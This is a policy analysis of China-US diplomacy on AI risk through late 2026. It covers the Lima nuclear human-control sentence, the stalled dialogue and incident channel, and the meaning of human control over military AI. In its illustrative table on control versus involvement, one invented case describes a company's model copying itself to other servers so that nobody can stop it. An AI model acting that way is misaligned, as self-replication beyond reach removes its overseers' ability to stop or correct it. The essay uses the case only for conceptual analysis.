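The Lima sentence had almost no visible follow-up. The two governments did not formally discuss AI risks between the Geneva talks of May 2024 and the Beijing summit of May 2026, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. China announced no new rule after Lima. The US Congress did write into its annual defense law in December 2024 that AI must not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear orders, but members of Congress had proposed a stricter rule in 2023, so Lima probably had little influence on the law.

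In May 2026 the Chinese foreign ministry announced an intergovernmental dialogue on AI but did not mention its scope. Treasury Secretary Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models from non-state actors. He expected them to start within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months. China's commerce ministry disclosed the first session on September 24, in a briefing mostly about tariffs and trade councils. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that the session took place during the eighth round of trade consultations, in the United States. Because this session had already taken place, the September 25 texts refer to the November meeting as the "next" one. The ministry's spokesperson did not say what the two sides had discussed about AI.

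| Date | What the governments announced | What they are known to have done by December 4, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | The need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | No joint follow-up |
| May 2026 | A dialogue on AI | A first session in September, within the trade consultations |
| September 2026 | Another session in November and a channel for AI incidents | No announced session; the channel was still in preparation on November 10 |
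| November 2026 | Xi's call for human control of all AI; Bessent's account of an understanding on military AI; Trump's "joint guardrails" | No joint text and no details |

Neither government appears to have announced that the November session took place. It may have been held quietly, since the September session became public only through a brief remark, or officials might count the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen as the session. If it did take place, it produced no public result.

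Trade officials kept to their schedule better. The two presidents had also agreed in May to set up a Board of Trade, and its working group on agriculture held its first meeting in Beijing on November 23 and 24. China's commerce ministry announced the meeting the next day, according to Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). The ministry could have announced an AI session just as easily. But a delay of a few weeks would not mean much, and the presidents expected to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami.

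The incident channel was also unfinished. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Bessent said in a November 10 speech that the two countries "are establishing" it. He also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Neither side appears to have named a contact office, announced a test call or reported using the channel.

Even a working channel may go unused in a crisis. Kimmel recalls that during the 2023 spy balloon incident, the US defense secretary tried to reach his counterpart on a telephone line built for such emergencies, and the Chinese military did not connect the call. Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS, Tsinghua University's security research center, suggests starting with designated emergency contact points in the relevant agencies (*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026). This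 would be a modest step, but each government could easily show that it had acted by telling the other which office will answer.

### Control and involvement

The accounts of the Shenzhen meeting differ in their subject and in whose views they report. Xinhua's report, carried by Global Times (2026), attributes the call for human control to Xi alone. In a television interview the next day, Bessent said both presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions. He added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". The American government had not published its own account when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* went to press.

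A person controls a system if they can direct, correct or stop it. A person is involved in a decision if they take some part in it. Either is possible without the other, as these invented cases show.

| Case | Do people have control? | Is a person involved? |
|---|---|---|
| A ship's gun fires at incoming missiles by itself, but an officer can switch it off | Yes | Not in each decision to fire |
| An AI system recommends an air strike, and a commander has ten seconds to approve it | In name, but hardly in practice | Yes |
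| A commander launches drones that choose their own targets and cannot be recalled | Not after the launch | Yes, at the launch |
| A company's model copies itself to other servers, and nobody can stop it | No | Not a military decision, so Bessent's account does not apply |

The two governments have long preferred different words for military AI. In a 2022 working paper submitted to the UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, China said that acceptable weapons could have a high degree of autonomy as long as they were always under human control, which included people being able to suspend them at any time. The ship's gun is under human control by that definition. China described unacceptable weapons as having several features together, including that nobody could stop them once they had started, and few armies would want to build such a weapon.

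The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" rather than "human control." American diplomats have resisted "control" in the UN talks, partly because it could suggest that a person has to operate the weapon by hand throughout. Bessent's "involved" is consistent with this avoidance of "control," although he may have been speaking loosely.

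His second phrase, about autonomy in major actions, is stricter than the first because it rules something out. But "major" is undefined, and Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. Invading an island is clearly a major action. Jamming a satellite or sinking an unmanned boat might not be, though either could start a war.

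Both armed forces are meanwhile giving AI a larger role. On September 30, five days after the Washington summit ended, US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, according to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026). Two Senate bills intended to preserve human accountability in American weapons had not passed. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the People's Liberation Army wants AI to speed up its decisions so it can act faster than its opponents. None of this clearly breaks either version of the Shenzhen understanding, which suggests that both versions permit a great deal.

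### Summits, votes and a proposal to extend Lima

The Lima sentence does not appear to have changed China's position in other negotiations on military AI. China joined a general call for responsible military AI at the first international summit on the subject, in The Hague in February 2023. It did not endorse the more detailed text at Seoul in September 2024, two months before Lima. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a declaration that included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons. Neither China nor the United States endorsed it.

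In late 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution closer to the subject of the Lima statement, its first on AI in the command, control and communication systems of nuclear weapons. The resolution calls on nuclear-armed states to affirm publicly that these systems will remain under human control and will not start a nuclear attack by themselves. More than 110 countries supported it. The United States and Russia voted against it, and China does not appear to have supported it.

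A government can vote against the resolution and still oppose letting machines launch missiles. The resolution covers whole command systems, whereas Lima covers only the decision to use the weapons, and nuclear powers dislike having other countries tell them how to run their forces. Still, two governments that had affirmed human control in one sentence declined to affirm it in a longer text with more duties. The American record also makes it hard to call this a specifically Chinese habit. Washington endorsed the Seoul text under Biden and declined the Spanish one under Trump, which suggests that the change of president mattered more than the wording.

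In May 2026, Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua CISS, proposed building on the Lima consensus. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, the "horizontal" part of his plan would bring in Britain, France and Russia and then take the commitment to the UN, while the "vertical" part would add detailed, operational frameworks for assessing and controlling the risks. He considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, so he wants the two governments to agree on mutually acceptable red lines for its use.

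There was soon a good opportunity to act on the horizontal part. After meeting Xi on November 19, Trump joined him and Russian President Vladimir Putin for the first summit of the three countries' leaders. They issued a declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026) reports that all three governments published similar versions of the declaration, which differ mainly in the order of the names.

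A clause on human control would have fitted beside that sentence. But the nuclear clauses quoted in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) cover fighting a nuclear war, reducing risks and preventing proliferation, not who or what may order a launch. The promised dialogue has no date, venue or agenda. The governments were clearly able to agree on a written text that day, so the lack of a procedure does not explain why they left the AI understanding unwritten. They may have considered it too vague to print, or Beijing may not have shared Bessent's view of what the presidents had agreed.

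The vertical part of Sun's proposal would require the nuclear powers to discuss how their command systems work, which they have always guarded closely. It would also do more to prevent an accident than adding signatories would, since Russia could repeat the Lima sentence without changing anything.

### Whether interests set the limit

A rival explanation for this record is that governments act when it suits them, whatever phrase they have agreed on. The sentence about nuclear war helps test this because leaders have issued it several times. President Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev adopted it in Geneva in November 1985. By the end of 1987 their governments had agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers and signed a treaty to eliminate a whole class of missiles. The five recognized nuclear powers repeated the sentence in January 2022. Croucher notes that Russia invaded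 Ukraine 52 days later and began hinting at nuclear use. The wording was the same both times, so it cannot explain the difference. Reagan and Gorbachev both wanted to reduce their arsenals.

The 2015 cyber pledge is a stronger example of agreed wording that may have led to action. Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would knowingly support the theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. The next year, the American security company FireEye reported that break-ins by suspected Chinese groups had fallen sharply. But the fall had begun in 2014, before the pledge, when Washington was charging Chinese officers with hacking and Xi was reorganizing the military. American officials later accused China of resuming the theft. Kimmel calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable because neither side trusted the other to judge "intent".

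Kimmel also asked two groups to rate twelve possible topics for an AI dialogue. One group was seven former US officials who had taken part in official talks with China, and the other was six people from unofficial expert dialogues on AI safety. They scored each topic from 1 to 5 for feasibility (the chance that official talks could make meaningful progress) and for value in reducing serious risks.

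Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials rated only two topics above 50 percent for feasibility: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to find and fix security holes in open-source software. The unofficial experts were more optimistic about nearly every topic. When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, the leading topics also included keeping AI from helping with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, biosecurity controls on models, and risks from non-state actors.

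The two countries had already agreed on a sentence about nuclear risk in Lima, which could explain that topic's high score. The software topic had no comparable agreed wording. But both countries would lose from an accidental nuclear war or from hackers exploiting software that everyone uses, which supports the explanation from interests. The support is weak because the survey had only thirteen respondents, most of them from Kimmel's own contacts, and the official group included no Chinese officials. Respondents also scored topics, not wording. A direct test would be to describe the same topic to two groups of Chinese officials, using Western terms for one and approved terms for the other, and compare the scores.

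Xiao, who knows both vocabularies well, writes that experts already discuss many of the technical questions, so the principal obstacles are "less technical than political". She asked both governments in September to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue, and criticized Beijing for not having set out its own agenda.

Washington did roughly the opposite of what she had asked by issuing the chip rule in November, the month the AI session was due. Bessent, whose department helped direct the rule, had also worked to create the AI dialogue with his Chinese counterpart, Vice Premier He Lifeng, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

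The rule may have stopped the November session, but no official has said so. The agriculture group met only a week after the rule, so evidently not all talks were broken off. Beijing had a strong interest in keeping the trade truce, which was due for renewal by January 10, and perhaps less interest in an AI dialogue that had so far offered it little.

American interests also limit action. Trump had long argued that regulation would hold back American companies and help China to lead, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). His argument resembles China's suspicion of containment, since each government fears that safety rules would benefit the other. Writing a proposal in Beijing's official language would not ease that fear in Washington.

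On November 20 Trump nonetheless announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails", and he told Fox News that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". KJZZ found no details about what the guardrails would be or when anyone would negotiate them, and noted that Trump was under pressure from growing technology outages at home. The outages may have given him a new interest in safety. But he also told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", and if he believes this, he will probably not accept rules that would make the United States lose its lead.

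Supporters of using Chinese official terms can fairly object that nobody has yet tried it properly. The Lima sentence came largely from Western texts, and the September agreements used plain words, so the record is better evidence about agreed wording in general than about Chinese official terms. It does show that a shared phrase achieves little when neither government has assigned anyone to act on it.

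### Binding limits or an exchange of practices

American specialists disagree about what the dialogue should try to produce. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would "likely place some constraints on China's development of AI", together with "modest constraints" on American capabilities. In the Brookings Institution commentary *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) quote McGuire but argue that the dialogue should not be a negotiation.

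In their version, technical experts from both governments would meet regularly and exchange methods for a short list of risks, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, help with weapons, and errors that could cause catastrophic damage to critical infrastructure. They would compare how they test models before release and keep them within safe environments. Each country would adopt measures because it found them useful, without waiting for the other, an approach Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls "parallel" action. Red lines and limits on releasing models might follow once the two sides had rebuilt some trust.

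MacCarthy and Schonander use the Lima announcement as their model. They argue that each government already wanted humans to decide on nuclear use, so the two sides negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. If they are right, that would explain why the announcement changed so little.

Parallel action suits problems that each country would want to solve anyway. For example, an American laboratory that learns a better way to detect a dangerous model can use it whether or not Chinese laboratories do. The approach is weaker where caution puts one side at a disadvantage. If a company delays its best model for six months while its foreign rival does not, it may lose customers and its government may lose a military advantage. Each side might accept the delay only if the other did too, which requires the kind of bargain McGuire proposes.

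His approach faces more obstacles. Both sides would need a way to check compliance, and Beijing would have to accept limits on its development from a government that also restricts its access to chips. MacCarthy and Schonander warn that China would regard pressure on its open-source models as a way to hold it back. A remark by Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan University, supports that warning. AI Safety in China quotes her as saying that China would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks that the United States alone had defined.

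Under both positions, export controls would stay out of the AI dialogue, although McGuire favors tightening them. The November rule shows how hard it is to separate the two subjects when the same officials handle both.

The choice of participants matters under either plan. In Geneva in 2024, according to MacCarthy and Schonander, the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, and the talks drifted into politics and trade. The 2026 dialogue began inside the trade consultations, so it could easily have a similar problem, with economic officials on both sides and too few people who test models.

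An exchange of practices is a more realistic next step than binding limits, which would demand far more of the two governments. They have not yet shown that they can hold a second session on time. But an exchange should produce something others can see, such as a shared test or a list of contact offices. Otherwise, regular meetings could go on for years without making anyone safer.

### What human control would mean in practice

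Precise wording matters most once governments want to check each other's conduct. They would then need to specify which decisions "human control" covers, who makes them, how much time that person has, and what record is kept. The table gives illustrative answers for military AI, but neither government has proposed them.

| Question | Wording so far | A more usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which decisions? | "The decision to use nuclear weapons"; "major military actions" | Any order to use nuclear weapons or to call off their use, and any first attack on the other country's territory or forces |
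| Which person? | "Human"; "humans" | A leader or officer whom the government has designated in advance and who has the authority to refuse |
| How much time? | No wording | Enough to check the system's advice against an independent source; if the person does not answer, the system does nothing |
| What record? | No wording | A protected log of the system's advice, the evidence it displayed, the decision, the person who made it and the time |

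The list of decisions would settle many disputes about "major" actions. It leaves out defensive weapons that have only seconds to react, such as the ship's gun. The governments could require that an officer always be able to switch these weapons off. The list also leaves out early warning, where a false alarm could mislead a leader who has full control over the final order. A stricter definition would require a trained officer to assess each warning before it reaches the leader.

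The time requirement is the hardest to meet. A missile fired from a nearby submarine can arrive in less than fifteen minutes, so no nuclear power will promise its leader half an hour to think. A rule that treats silence as refusal avoids setting a minimum time. It could still worry a government that fears an attack on its leaders, because killing the person with authority would also prevent retaliation. Governments usually address this by naming successors in advance, and the rule could use the same list.

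The record would mainly help each government check its own forces. Neither would show the other its nuclear logs, but each could explain its procedure and, after an accident, send a short extract through the incident channel. Exercises would make the logs more informative. Liao warned that under wartime pressure commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations. An army could test for this by mixing false recommendations into its drills and counting how often officers reject them. If officers never reject them, the machine mostly controls the decisions even though a person is involved in each one.
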